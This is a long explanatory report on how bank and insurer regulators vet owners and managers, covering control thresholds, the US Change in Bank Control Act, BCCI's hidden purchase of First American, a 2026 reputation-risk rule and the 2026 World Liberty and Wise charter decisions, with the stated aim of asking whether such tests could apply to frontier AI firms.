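# Fit-and-proper tests and change-in-control approval for owners of banks and insurers, and whether they could apply to frontier AI firms

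## How financial regulators vet owners and managers

A fit-and-proper test is a regulator's judgement of whether a person has the integrity, competence and finances to own or run a regulated firm. Such tests are used mainly in banking and insurance. Someone who wants to buy a third of a bank, unlike someone buying a third of a supermarket chain, must tell the regulator beforehand, supply a personal history and an account of where the money comes from, and wait for a decision. The Basel Committee, a body of bank supervisors from the larger economies, sets out the common approach for banks in *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024), and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) does so for insurers in *ICPs and ComFrame* (2024). Each country turns these standards into law in its own way. Whether a similar test could work for frontier AI developers, the companies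 that train the most capable AI models, depends partly on why it exists in finance and whom it applies to.

### Why the owner of a bank matters

In most companies, managers answer to a board and the board to shareholders, and the authorities stay out unless somebody appears to have committed a crime. *When the music stops* (Oliveira, Walters and Zamil, 2023), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, explains that banks also answer to the public because they look after depositors' money and survive only as long as people trust them with it. Insurers are in a similar position because they collect premiums years before they pay claims, and a customer who has paid into a life policy for two decades cannot easily start again elsewhere.

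An owner with enough influence over a bank can steer its money towards himself. Suppose a bank holds $1,000 million of deposits and $80 million of its shareholders' own money, and one man owns half the shares, worth $40 million. The bank lends $200 million to another company he owns, which never repays it. The loss wipes out the shareholders' $80 million and leaves the bank $120 million short of what it owes depositors. The owner has lost $40 million on his shares, but his other company has kept the $200 million.

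Related lending is a bank's lending to companies its owners control. The best-known evidence that it can turn into looting comes from Mexico in the 1990s. *Related Lending* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Zamarripa, 2003) found that a fifth of commercial loans there went to firms the banks' owners controlled, at interest rates four percentage points below those for unrelated borrowers. According to *Looting Mexican Banks*, the NBER's digest of the study, 77.4% of the related loans defaulted, compared with 32.1% of the others, and the banks recovered about 30 cents less on each dollar. When the crisis came, the owners lost their banks but kept their industrial companies.

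Maurer and Haber (2007) argue in *Related Lending and Economic Performance* that related lending need not lead to looting. They studied Mexican banks between 1888 and 1913, when the practice was also widespread. In their view, bankers often lend to people they know because strangers are hard to judge and contracts hard to enforce, and looting depends on whether anyone has a reason to monitor the directors. If someone does, a regulator might only need to watch the loans, whoever owns the bank. Modern deposit insurance weakens that case somewhat, because insured depositors have little reason to monitor anyone. American regulators both limit what a bank may lend to its insiders and vet the people who want to buy it.

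When a bank's losses exceed its shareholders' money, the rest falls on depositors or whoever has guaranteed the deposits. Oliveira and colleagues report that 465 American banks failed between 2008 and 2012, costing the deposit insurance fund $86.6 billion. Banks pay premiums into that fund, and the government backs it. The paper attributes the failures of that crisis to weak boards, poor risk management and badly designed pay, so the figure measures what bank failures cost other people, not how much owners stole.

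An owner can harm a bank without stealing from it. A buyer who has borrowed heavily to pay for a bank may need to draw money out of it to service the debt, or may have nothing left to put in when the bank needs capital. In its 1979 policy statement *Change in Bank Control*, the US Federal Reserve said it would consider a buyer's debts and the likelihood of "unreasonable demands on the resources of the institution". The stated purpose of the policy was public confidence in banks. The Federal Reserve also promised to keep delays and interference in private sales to a minimum, because every review holds up a sale and most buyers are harmless.

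### Control and the 10% line

Regulators vet only people who have, or are about to gain, control of a firm, meaning enough shares, votes or influence to steer it. That can be far less than a majority. *Change in Bank Control* (2023), a manual from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, says a person controls a bank if they can direct its management or policies, or vote 25% or more of any class of its voting shares. At 10% or more, the OCC presumes control if the shares are of the widely held kind that companies must register under securities law, or if nobody else would hold more of them.

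The European Central Bank's explainer *What is a qualifying holding?* defines this EU term as a stake of 10% or more of a bank's capital or voting rights, or a smaller stake that gives significant influence over its management, for instance through a board representative or a veto over decisions. For insurers, the IAIS lets each country set its own thresholds. Supervisors typically require notification when a stake reaches a level between 5% and 10%, and approval at a higher level.

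Anna Keller, a hypothetical investor, buys 9% of a listed bank in the euro area. She has no board seat, no veto and no other way to influence management. She files nothing, and no banking regulator checks her background. A year later, she wants to raise her stake to 12%.

Once Keller decides to cross the 10% threshold, she becomes a "proposed acquirer" and must notify the national supervisor before she buys. The supervisor passes the file to the ECB. In the change-in-control review that follows, regulators examine her reputation, her finances and the source of her money, usually within 60 working days, and then allow the purchase, attach conditions to it or oppose it. If she buys without notifying them, they can suspend her voting rights. The size of her stake triggers the review, so regulators had no occasion to examine her honesty when she held 9%.

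If she bought 12% of a listed American bank, the OCC would presume that she had control. She could either file a notice at least 60 days before the purchase or try to rebut the presumption. To rebut it, she would normally make written promises not to influence the bank, called passivity commitments. She would hold the shares only as an investment, stay off the board herself, limit her contact with management to what is usual for a shareholder, and let management vote her shares from 10% upwards in the same proportions as everyone else's. In the euro area, such promises would not spare her the review. Under the ECB's *Guide on qualifying holding procedures* (2023), a buyer's integrity matters whatever the size of the stake or the buyer's plans, and being passive only lightens the check on professional competence.

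The threshold would be easy to evade if Keller could stay at 9% and have her husband buy the other 3%. Regulators therefore combine the stakes of shareholders they judge to be acting in concert. The OCC presumes that immediate family members act in concert unless they show otherwise. The ECB looks for an agreement, which may be written or oral, explicit or tacit, and even a shareholder who has only agreed to abstain can be party to one. Ordinary shareholder pressure, such as voting together to reject the directors' pay, does not by itself count as acting in concert.

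Layered ownership raises a similar difficulty, because the registered shareholder may be a holding company. Regulators trace the chain of ownership up to the person at the top, the ultimate beneficial owner. The IAIS says supervisors should have the power to refuse a purchase if they cannot identify that person.

A shareholder can sometimes cross the 10% threshold without buying any shares. If the bank bought back and cancelled 12 of every 100 of its shares, Keller's original 9 would become 9 out of 88, or just over 10%. The ECB expects her to report that as soon as she notices.

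### When regulators look

Regulators first vet owners and managers when a firm applies for a licence. In the United States, a bank's licence is called a charter, and nobody may take deposits as a bank without one. The Basel Committee expects the licensing authority to assess the major shareholders, including those who hold shares through nominees, identify the source of the starting capital, and determine whether the shareholders could supply more. The authority assesses the proposed directors and senior managers at the same time.

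If regulators vetted owners only at licensing, a person who could not get a licence might wait until somebody more respectable had one and then buy the firm. The IAIS gives this as a main reason for reviewing changes of control, and it asks supervisors to check that they are not approving an arrangement they would have refused at the licensing stage. The Basel Committee takes the same position and adds that supervisors should be able to reverse a change of ownership if they find it was based on false information.

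Under most of these reviews, a person may not take the stake or the post until the regulator has agreed or a deadline has passed. The deadline matters in the United States, where regulators formally decide only whether to object. Under the Federal Reserve's statement, a buyer who has filed a complete notice may go ahead after 60 days if the Board has neither disapproved the purchase nor extended the period. A person who inherits a controlling stake reports it afterwards, because an inheritance cannot wait for a regulator.

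Regulators may also vet a manager on appointment, even if the firm's ownership has not changed. Practice varies more here. The IAIS accepts a check either before the appointment or as soon as possible after it.

The IAIS requires owners and managers to "be and remain suitable", so they must still meet the standard after approval. This requirement, known as continuing suitability, depends heavily in practice on regulators hearing about relevant changes. The Basel Committee therefore wants banks to report any material information that could count against a major shareholder or director as soon as they learn of it. A bank may be reluctant to report suspicions about its dominant shareholder, which is one reason supervisors also collect the names and holdings of large shareholders themselves.

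### Owners and managers

Owners and managers face different tests. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors asks for integrity from both. It also asks for financial soundness from owners, who may have to put in more capital when the firm is in trouble, and competence from managers, who make the daily decisions. A rich heir with no knowledge of insurance could therefore pass as an owner but fail as a chief executive.

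Regulators consider much the same evidence of integrity for both. The IAIS lists criminal convictions and pending cases, unpaid debts, false statements to authorities, earlier refusals by other regulators, and dismissals from senior posts. No single item is decisive, and the regulator should consider how serious each one was, how long ago it happened and how the person has behaved since. Nearly all of these items concern past conduct, so the regulator has little evidence about a newcomer who has never held a position of trust.

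The tests for owners and managers overlap when a buyer intends to run the firm or choose its managers. The ECB expects an owner who wants to set a bank's strategy to be professionally competent, and if a buyer plans to appoint new directors, the ECB assesses them in the same review as the buyer.

Supervisors also have different remedies for unfit managers and unfit owners. They can have a manager retrained, suspended or replaced while the firm keeps operating. They cannot dismiss a shareholder, so for an owner who has become unsuitable, the IAIS suggests suspending voting rights, annulling votes already cast, or ordering a sale by a set date. But a forced sale requires a buyer, whom the supervisor must also vet.

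Countries differ in how they divide their effort between vetting owners and vetting managers. The United States concentrates on owners. Outside special cases such as new banks and changes of control, the OCC's *Changes in Directors and Senior Executive Officers* (2019) requires advance notice of new directors and senior executives mainly from banks that are in trouble or short of capital. The EU vets both bank owners and board members. The United Kingdom vets owners under guidance such as the Financial Conduct Authority's *Prudential assessment of acquisitions and increases in control* (2024). It also approves senior managers in advance and makes each of them personally responsible for a named part of the business.

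## The US Change in Bank Control Act and BCCI's hidden purchase of First American

American regulators vet the people who buy banks mainly under the Change in Bank Control Act, which Congress passed in 1978 and which took effect in March 1979. Before then, companies generally needed the Federal Reserve's approval to buy a bank, but individuals did not. In 1981, the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), a foreign bank that American regulators distrusted, secretly took over a banking group based in Washington by having wealthy investors pose as the buyers. The Federal Reserve approved the purchase after checking the investors' backgrounds and questioning several of them.

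### What a buyer must file

Anna Keller, the hypothetical investor who wanted 12% of a listed American bank, could avoid a review by promising to be passive. Suppose she wants a say in running the bank and files a notice instead. The regulator she files with depends on the kind of bank. The OCC reviews purchases of national banks. The Federal Reserve reviews purchases of bank holding companies (companies that own banks) and of state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, reviews purchases of other insured state banks.

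The Change in Bank Control Act of 1978 exempts purchases covered by the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, under which a company usually needs the Federal Reserve's approval to buy a bank. Founders of a new bank apply for a charter instead, and states vet the owners of insurers.

Regulators have closed several ways for buyers to stay nominally below the 10% and 25% thresholds. The FDIC presumes in its staff manual, *Notice of Acquisition of Control* (2019), that buying options or convertible securities amounts to buying the shares. It treats buying a defaulted loan secured by a bank's shares the same way, because the buyer could foreclose and take the shares.

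The presumptions about acting in concert also extend beyond husbands and wives. The FDIC counts in-laws as immediate family, so if Keller bought 6% of a listed bank and her brother-in-law bought 5%, they would have to file jointly or show that they were acting independently. The agencies make the same presumption about a company and its controlling shareholder if both own shares in the bank, about a trust and its trustee, and about people who have an agreement, written or not, about buying or voting the shares.

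Keller fills in two forms. The Interagency Notice of Change in Control describes the purchase and any plans to merge the bank, sell its assets or change its business. The Interagency Biographical and Financial Report covers her background and finances. The FDIC does not require the biographical form, but she must still supply all the information it covers, along with her fingerprints and her consent to the release of information about her.

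The act sets the minimum contents of the notice, and the Federal Reserve repeated them in its 1979 policy statement. Keller must give her personal history, her business background, and her main business activities and affiliations over the past five years. She must also disclose any significant legal or administrative proceedings pending against her and any criminal indictment or conviction. The act calls for five years of financial statements, but regulators normally let an individual submit a current statement of assets and debts and a summary of income instead.

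The act requires these personal details for each person "by whom or on whose behalf" the purchase is to take place, so Keller must also identify anyone she is buying for. She must state the source and amount of the money and, if she has borrowed any of it, name the parties to the loan and disclose any understandings she has with them. A nominee, who holds shares in their own name for somebody else, could not answer truthfully without revealing the real owner.

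By law, the agency must investigate Keller's competence, experience, integrity and financial ability, and independently check that her answers are accurate and complete. FDIC staff send the fingerprints to the FBI, verify where the money is coming from, and give the other banking agencies 30 days to comment. The OCC looks for unexplained gaps in a buyer's employment history. It can also subpoena records and take testimony if it suspects a false answer. Keller must announce the purchase in a local newspaper so that the public can comment.

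### Grounds for refusal and the deadline

The agency can disapprove the purchase on six grounds. Two concern monopoly and competition. It can also object if the buyer's finances or the bank's prospects could endanger the bank or its depositors, if the purchase would harm the Deposit Insurance Fund, or if the buyer fails to supply all the required information. The ground closest to a fit-and-proper test lets the agency object if the "competence, experience, or integrity" of the buyer or the proposed managers indicates that letting the buyer control the bank would be against the interests of depositors or the public.

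In 2006, Congress added the bank's future prospects to the factors regulators consider, partly because some buyers were using existing banks to avoid applying for a new one. A bank that has sold or wound down its business may still have its charter and deposit insurance. Someone who buys this shell, which regulators call a stripped charter, can in effect start a new bank. The FDIC wants such buyers to provide the same information as the founders of a new bank.

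When judging a buyer's integrity, the OCC gives the most weight to official proceedings involving fraud, dishonesty, breach of trust, organised crime, or violations of banking and securities law. Court judgments and consent orders, which settle a case without a trial, can both count against a buyer. So can having run or controlled a bank that regulators had to take over. The buyer can argue that the conduct has stopped or no longer matters. If the OCC receives damaging information from other sources, it must let the buyer correct or challenge that information before deciding.

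The 60-day review starts when the notice is complete. The agency can add 30 days at its own discretion, then up to two 45-day periods for specified reasons, such as inaccurate information or a lack of cooperation. A review can therefore last up to 180 days. Under the FDIC's manual, the purchase is automatically approved if the agency misses the deadline. The OCC may approve a buyer before all background checks are back, and seek a remedy if they later reveal a problem.

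The 60-day deadline protects buyers from regulators that put off a decision. It puts more pressure on regulators when the buyer has a complicated history spread over several countries, although they can delay its start by asking for missing information. An agency must also be ready to defend a refusal. Under Regulation Y, the Federal Reserve's rules for bank owners, the Board must explain a disapproval in writing within three days, and the buyer has ten days to request a hearing. The buyer can then go to court.

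The agencies have fewer powers after the purchase. For a year, the bank must report any change of chief executive or director within ten days. The OCC can fine anyone who took control without filing a notice, or require them to sell, but the 1978 act does not provide for regular re-examination of approved owners.

### Passivity commitments and index funds

A buyer with between 10% and 25% of a class of voting shares can usually rebut the presumption of control by signing passivity commitments. The buyer promises to stay off the board, give up an independent vote on shares from 10% upwards, do only ordinary banking business with the bank, and not pledge the new shares as security for a loan from a financial institution. The buyer also agrees that any breach will count as an intentional exercise of control, so the OCC need not prove that the breach gave the buyer real influence. Buyers cannot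 rebut the presumption if they hold at least 15% of a class of voting shares and their whole investment comes to a third or more of the bank's equity.

Managers of large index funds, such as BlackRock and Vanguard, rely on such commitments. An index fund buys shares in every company in a stock-market index, roughly in proportion to each company's size. As savers have moved money into these funds, their managers have come to hold 10% or more of many banks without picking any of them individually. Critics doubt that shareholders this large are passive, because they vote at annual meetings and talk to directors. Regulators depend largely on the managers' assurances that they stay within the limits. Fund managers answer that they do not want to run banks and that a full review of every such stake would delay routine share purchases.

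In July 2024, the FDIC's board proposed to review more of these stakes itself. Many banks belong to holding companies, and the FDIC's existing rules require no separate notice when the Federal Reserve reviews a purchase of holding-company shares. The proposal would have ended this exemption, so a buyer of 10% of a holding company that owned an FDIC-supervised bank might also have had to satisfy the FDIC. The FDIC argued that it had a particular interest because it runs the Deposit Insurance Fund.

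The Bank Policy Institute (2024), which represents large banks, asked the FDIC to withdraw the proposal. The institute argued that the act refers throughout to "the appropriate Federal banking agency" in the singular and requires that agency to send the others a copy of each notice, which would be pointless if they were all reviewing the same purchase. On the FDIC's reading, a single purchase could need three reviews. The institute also warned that investors would become reluctant to buy bank shares, making it harder for banks to raise capital.

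The legal argument was about which agency should check whether passive investors were keeping their promises, and the Federal Reserve could have checked more closely without any change in the law. Michael Hsu, then the acting head of the OCC, voted for the proposal but wanted the three agencies to agree on an approach before anyone finalized it. The FDIC withdrew the proposal in March 2025, after a change of administration. By then Vanguard and BlackRock had signed passivity agreements with the FDIC itself.

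### How BCCI bought First American

Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded BCCI and designed it to be hard to supervise. The main account of what followed is *The BCCI Affair* (1992), a Senate report by the Democrat John Kerry and the Republican Hank Brown. According to the report, BCCI was incorporated in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands but ran its business from London. No regulator supervised the whole bank, and for years it split its accounts between two auditors, neither of whom could examine them all.

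John Heimann, New York's chief banking regulator in the mid-1970s, was among the first American officials to deal with BCCI's use of nominees. A young Pakistani with little money of his own, backed by BCCI, had applied to take over a New York bank. According to *The Regulators*, a chapter of Kerry and Brown's report, Heimann found that nobody could establish BCCI's true financial position, and he stopped the application. BCCI then tried to buy another New York bank through another nominee and failed again.

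BCCI's later nominees were wealthy. In January 1978, the Saudi businessman Ghaith Pharaon bought a controlling stake in the National Bank of Georgia from Bert Lance, who had been President Carter's budget director. Heimann, who had become Comptroller of the Currency, the head of the OCC, soon learned that BCCI was paying Lance a large salary. He suspected that Pharaon was a front for BCCI. Pharaon told OCC staff that BCCI was only advising him. The staff were unsure whether to believe him, but the OCC let the purchase stand. Kerry and Brown thought it may have done so because no other buyer was available.

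BCCI's most important target was Financial General Bankshares, a bank holding company in Washington. The nominal buyer was Credit and Commerce American Holdings (CCAH), registered in the Netherlands Antilles. Its shareholders were rich and well-connected Middle Easterners, including rulers of Gulf emirates and Kamal Adham, a former head of Saudi intelligence.

The Change in Bank Control Act was already in force, but CCAH was a company seeking to buy a bank holding company, so it needed approval under the older Bank Holding Company Act instead. The Federal Reserve approved the purchase in 1981. Which law applied made little difference to the investigation, because both required the Federal Reserve to judge the buyers' finances and the people who would run the bank. If anything, the Bank Holding Company Act put the Federal Reserve in a stronger position, because the buyer needed its approval.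 Under the Change in Bank Control Act, a buyer could go ahead if the regulator did not object in time.

The Federal Reserve took the application seriously. The investors' banks and accountants supplied documents showing that the investors could afford the shares without borrowing. The State Department, the Commerce Department and the CIA reported nothing against them. The Federal Reserve also held a hearing, which was unusual, and four of the investors appeared and denied that BCCI was involved.

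CCAH's lawyers added to its credibility. Clark Clifford had been secretary of defense, and Baldwin Tuttle had been a lawyer at the Federal Reserve. The lawyers and shareholders assured the Federal Reserve that BCCI was neither financing nor directing the takeover. Kerry and Brown concluded that these assurances were untrue, that the Federal Reserve would not have approved the purchase without them, and that the Federal Reserve already had substantial circumstantial evidence that BCCI was the real buyer.

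The Federal Reserve obtained a commitment that BCCI would not finance or control CCAH, but allowed BCCI to continue as the shareholders' investment adviser and to pass information to them. This gave BCCI a cover story, because if its officials discussed the bank's business with the shareholders, an outsider could not tell whether they were advising the owners or acting as the owners themselves.

CCAH renamed the group First American, and Clifford became its chairman. BCCI placed two of its long-serving officials at First American's New York bank, where they kept receiving benefits from BCCI, according to *BCCI in the United States, Part Two*, another chapter of the Senate report. In 1986, First American bought the National Bank of Georgia from Pharaon, bringing together two groups that BCCI secretly owned. BCCI eventually acquired four American banks, which operated in seven states and the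 District of Columbia.

### How the ownership came to light

By early 1985, the CIA knew that BCCI had secretly bought First American. It told the Treasury and the OCC, but not the Federal Reserve, which was responsible for First American. The same year, the FDIC approved Pharaon's purchase of Independence Bank. The FDIC knew that he was a BCCI shareholder and planned to put a senior BCCI officer in charge, but it did not consult the Federal Reserve or the OCC. Early in 1989, tax investigators gave the Federal Reserve important information about who owned First American, but the Federal Reserve did not follow it up properly.

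Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, broke the case. He began investigating BCCI in 1989 after Kerry's Senate subcommittee passed him information. His office later told the Federal Reserve that BCCI had made large loans secured by First American's stock. The Federal Reserve opened a formal investigation in January 1991, ten years after the approval. It then forced BCCI to leave the United States and give up First American. Regulators closed BCCI around the world on 5 July 1991.

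In the spring of 1990, the Bank of England was trying to rescue BCCI and feared a run by depositors. When the Federal Reserve asked about BCCI's loans secured by First American's shares, the Bank withheld what it knew. Kerry and Brown estimated that this delayed the full American investigation by about eight months.

How much the men running First American knew remains disputed. Clifford and Robert Altman, his law partner and the group's other top official, said they had not known BCCI was involved. A draft House committee report concluded that they should have known, according to American Banker's *BCCI Role in U.S. Bank Detailed*. A New York jury acquitted Altman of criminal charges in 1993, and prosecutors did not try Clifford, who was in poor health. The Federal Reserve's *Second Amended Notice of Intent to Prohibit* (1998) made civil allegations against both men and sought to fine them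 and ban them from banking.

Congress responded with the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act of 1991. The Federal Reserve had largely been unable to oversee BCCI's declared American branches because they held state licences. Under the Act, a foreign bank needs the Federal Reserve's approval to open a branch even if a state will license it, and the Federal Reserve considers whether a home regulator supervises the whole bank. This addressed BCCI's structure, which no single regulator had been able to see in full. The Act did less about a rich individual who buys an American bank on somebody else's behalf.

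### Which check would have exposed the nominees

The young man who applied to take over a New York bank had little money of his own, a sign that somebody else might be paying, but the investors in CCAH gave no such sign. Suppose a sheikh worth $500 million buys $20 million of shares in a bank with a loan from BCCI, secured on the shares. BCCI has promised never to demand repayment and has agreed to take the shares back whenever it likes. The sheikh's accountant can honestly confirm that he has enough money to buy the shares, but he risks nothing, and BCCI can tell him how to vote. Kerry and Brown's *The BCCI Affair* lists front men, guarantees and buy-back agreements of this sort among BCCI's main techniques.

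Proof of wealth shows only that an investor could have paid. To find out whether he did, a regulator has to trace the money to its source and examine any loan agreement. A criminal record check would not have helped either, since the State Department and the CIA had found nothing against the investors, whose role in the fraud depended on their clean records and large fortunes.

The most useful question was whether anyone had lent the investors the money to buy First American, and on what terms. Congress had put that question into the 1978 act, and the Federal Reserve pursued it in 1981 even though the purchase fell under the older law. The investors and their lawyers answered falsely, and asking again would probably have produced the same denials. The evidence against them was in BCCI's loan records. Price Waterhouse's British firm, which audited BCCI, knew before 1990 of gross irregularities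 in the loans connected with First American but told no American regulator.

The Federal Reserve could not have inspected a foreign bank's books at will, but it could have withheld approval until the investors produced bank records tracing the money to its source and BCCI's auditors confirmed that BCCI had lent nothing against the shares. Under the 1978 act, an agency can reject a buyer for failing to supply required information, without proving that a hidden lender exists. Demanding this evidence from every foreign investor would slow many honest purchases, and some buyers' banks could not release records without breaking secrecy laws. In 1981, however, the Federal Reserve had specific reasons to suspect BCCI.

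Even with this check, a nominee could buy the shares with his own money and borrow from the real owner after the approval, so regulators would also need to learn about later loans. Under Regulation Y, a foreign bank must now file a report if it has lent money secured on 25% or more of any class of a state member bank's voting shares. Congress extended this kind of reporting to foreign banks in 1991. A bank as dishonest as BCCI might file nothing, so regulators still need another source, such as an auditor or a supervisor abroad, to check the reports against.

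Pooling what American agencies already knew would have been easier. In 1981 the OCC had information about BCCI's possible use of nominees, from the Georgia purchase and from BCCI's dealings with Bank of America, but it inadvertently failed to pass this on. With that information, the Federal Reserve could have compared two purchases of American banking groups by rich Middle Eastern investors who described BCCI as a mere adviser. The banking agencies now circulate each notice among themselves, which makes such comparisons more likely, although they still depend on somebody remembering the earlier case.

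Kerry and Brown thought the Federal Reserve had enough evidence to act on in 1981, but they were writing after BCCI's collapse, when it was much easier to see which clues had mattered. In 1981, officials had to weigh their suspicions against explicit denials, favourable reports from other departments and the reputation of Clifford, a former secretary of defense. They could have given his reputation less weight, because a lawyer acting for a buyer may know only what the client has told him.

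### The 2026 rule on reputation risk

Since 9 June 2026, a final rule (Federal Register, 2026) has barred two US bank regulators, the OCC and FDIC, from criticising a bank or acting against it because of reputation risk. The rule defines this as the risk that a bank's conduct will harm the public's view of it for reasons not clearly and directly related to its financial or operational condition. They may still act on concerns that a bank is running out of money or cannot protect its systems from attack.

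The two agencies adopted the rule after complaints that regulators had used reputation to press banks into dropping lawful but unpopular customers. They argued that examiners cannot reliably predict public opinion. The OCC also found that its ratings of banks' reputation risk did not help forecast failures once it had accounted for its other ratings. That evidence concerns the supervision of existing banks and does not show whether a buyer's reputation helps predict how the buyer will treat a bank.

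The rule does cover decisions about buyers. It counts the denial of an application as an adverse action, and the agencies' example is disapproving a change of control because a bank lacks internal controls on reputation risk. It also protects a bank's "institution-affiliated parties" from adverse action meant to punish lawful political or religious activity, protected speech, or lawful business that officials dislike for political reasons. Federal banking law defines that term to include anyone who has filed a change-in-control notice, so a buyer such as Keller is protected as soon as she files.

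But the agencies kept the integrity test. In a footnote, they cite their legal duty to investigate the competence, experience, integrity and financial ability of anyone who proposes to acquire a bank. They may continue to consider these matters, but not as a pretext for judging reputation risk. If Keller had made her fortune from a lawful but unpopular business, such as selling firearms, the OCC could not refuse her on the grounds that it expected customers to be offended, though it could still refuse her if she had a record of defrauding investors.

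Newspaper reports that Keller cheated her business partners would be harder to classify if no court had made such a finding. Dishonesty bears directly on her integrity, so the OCC could investigate the reports and act on what it confirmed. It would have trouble relying on the reports alone, because the agencies say they will treat a poorly supported reason for an action as possible evidence of an improper motive. Treating similar buyers inconsistently can also count as evidence. A cautious official may therefore want firmer proof before refusing someone for bad character.

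The OCC and FDIC rule on reputation risk would not have prevented a refusal in the BCCI case, because the suspicion in 1981 was that the investors were lying about who owned and financed CCAH. That concerned their honesty and the completeness of their application. The rule also binds only the OCC and the FDIC, while the Federal Reserve reviews purchases of holding companies. The Federal Reserve has also committed to dropping reputation risk from its supervision, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026), and it proposed a similar rule in February 2026.

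## Two US charter decisions of 2026: World Liberty and Wise

Anyone founding a bank needs a charter, and regulators vet the founders as part of the application. In the summer of 2026, the OCC decided two applications within four weeks. It refused Wise, a London payments company whose American arm had broken anti-money-laundering rules. It gave preliminary approval to World Liberty Trust Company, which belongs to a crypto business partly owned by President Trump's family. Whereas BCCI had hidden its ownership of First American from the regulator, one of World Liberty's owners was the president, who appoints the head of the OCC and can dismiss him.

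### How the OCC vets a bank's founders

Both companies wanted to open a national trust bank, which looks after customers' assets but does not take ordinary deposits or make conventional loans. World Liberty Trust Company's *Application to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2026) reproduces the questions that founders must answer. The questions cover the organisers (the people setting up the bank), the proposed directors and senior executives, and any individual or group acting in concert that will own or control at least 10% of the stock.

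Everyone on the list submits a biographical and financial report and a fingerprint card. So if Anna Keller took 12% of a new bank, she would disclose much the same information, including any borrowing, as if she had bought 12% of an existing one. The founders must describe potential conflicts of interest and any business dealings between the bank and its 10% shareholders.

The OCC (2026) warned in June that it might return an incomplete filing without deciding on it, for instance if it lacked the biographical and financial reports. On 17 July it returned an application from the crypto company Zerohash without giving a reason. This was the first digital-asset charter application it had sent back, according to Mintmark Brief's *Stablecoins & Tokenization, Week Ending August 14, 2026* (2026).

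The OCC's letter refusing Wise, *Corporate Decision #1381* (2026), sets out its criteria for new banks. The organisers should know banking law, and the managers and directors should have experience relevant to the planned business. The bank needs enough capital, a reasonable prospect of profit, sound operations and a name that does not mislead. If an existing company sponsors the bank, the OCC mainly considers the sponsor's resources and record, not the individual organisers'. It may refuse an application that raises a significant supervisory or compliance concern.

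The Change in Bank Control Act lists integrity as a ground for refusing a buyer, but these charter criteria do not mention it. Federal deposit insurance law adds other factors, including the managers' character and fitness. The OCC did not consider these factors for Wise because the proposed bank would have had no deposit insurance, and World Liberty's bank would have none either. Integrity can still count, because a founder's fraud conviction would surely be a significant supervisory concern. But the criteria mostly concern whether the founders can run a bank, and they do not cover an owner's public office.

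The OCC first grants the founders preliminary approval for a charter, usually with conditions. The founders then pay in the capital and meet the legal requirements for directors, and the OCC checks that they have done so before it issues the charter.

### What World Liberty disclosed about its owners

World Liberty Financial is a crypto company that Trump and his sons co-founded with the family of Steve Witkoff, now the president's special envoy. Its main product relevant here is USD1, a stablecoin, which is a digital token meant to always be worth one dollar. The issuer sells each token for a dollar, holds that dollar in bank deposits, government money-market funds or similar assets until the customer wants it back, and keeps the interest.

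About $4 billion of USD1 was in circulation in August 2026, according to Stablecoin Insider's *OCC Conditionally Approves World Liberty Trust Bank to Issue USD1* (2026). Another company, BitGo, was issuing the tokens and holding the reserve, but World Liberty wanted its own bank to do both. Token holders depend on that reserve much as depositors depend on a bank's assets.

World Liberty filed its application on 5 January 2026. The public part named five organisers, all of whom would become directors. Zachary Witkoff, Steve Witkoff's son, would be chairman and president. The application listed WLTC Holdings LLC as the bank's only shareholder, but the public part did not disclose that company's owners. The organisational chart, the business plan and the directors' biographical reports were in confidential exhibits. When asked to describe potential conflicts of interest, the organisers answered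 that they were "not aware" of any relating to the bank's operations.

The public learned about the owners from other sources. World Liberty Financial states on its website that an entity affiliated with Trump and certain family members owns 38% of it. NOTUS's *Trump Administration Greenlights World Liberty Financial Bank Charter* reports that the president owns 70% of that entity. That would give him about 27% of World Liberty Financial, but a regulator tracing control up the chain would attribute the full 38% to him if he controlled the entity.

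On 31 January, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a company called Aryam Investment 1 had agreed, a few days before Trump's inauguration, to buy a still larger stake, 49% of World Liberty Financial, for $500 million. The company's reported backer was Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. Two of his executives joined World Liberty Financial's five-member board. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, summarised the report in a letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

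Tahnoon also chairs MGX, an Emirati investment firm that used USD1 to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. Warren's letter cited an estimate that this brought World Liberty $80 million a year in interest. According to ABC News' *Trump-linked crypto venture World Liberty Trust granted bank status* (2026), the transaction later drew scrutiny because the Trump administration agreed to supply the UAE with advanced AI chips. This does not prove that the investment was exchanged for the chips, but it shows why a foreign official's stake in a president's company would concern people other than bank supervisors.

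The reported 38% and 49% stakes are in World Liberty Financial. The public application does not show how they translate into ownership of WLTC Holdings, or whether anyone behind either stake submitted fingerprints and a biographical report. In a 24 February letter published by Senator Reed's office, senators complained that the application disclosed nothing about the ultimate owners, although charter applications were supposed to be public with only limited exceptions.

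Unlike BCCI's nominees, World Liberty had given the OCC a full organisational chart, so the secrecy about its structure mainly prevented the public from checking the regulator's work. The OCC may also have had fewer records to compare with the chart. On 11 August, three days before the approval, the Treasury's financial-crime unit made permanent a rule that ended beneficial ownership reporting for American companies (Schleifer 2026, *Implications of the National Trust Bank Charter for World Liberty Trust Co*).

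### The objections and the approval

Warren had objected before the Emirati stake became public. In a letter of 13 January, also published by the Senate Banking Committee, she pointed out that Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, serves at the pleasure of the president. She argued that if the OCC chartered the bank, the president would in effect oversee his own financial company. She asked Gould to delay the review until Trump had sold his stake. American Banker's *OCC won't delay World Liberty Financial charter review* reported that Gould declined. When Warren asked in February to see the unredacted application, he told the committee he would be happy to consider her request.

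Other objections covered the foreign stake. The education fund of Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group, argued in a comment to the OCC that the agency could neither evaluate the application impartially nor supervise the bank afterwards (AFREF, 2026). It also wanted the Treasury to review the foreign control through the federal committee that examines foreign investment for national security risks. Representative Gregory Meeks asked the Treasury whether the chartering process could withstand political and geopolitical pressure.

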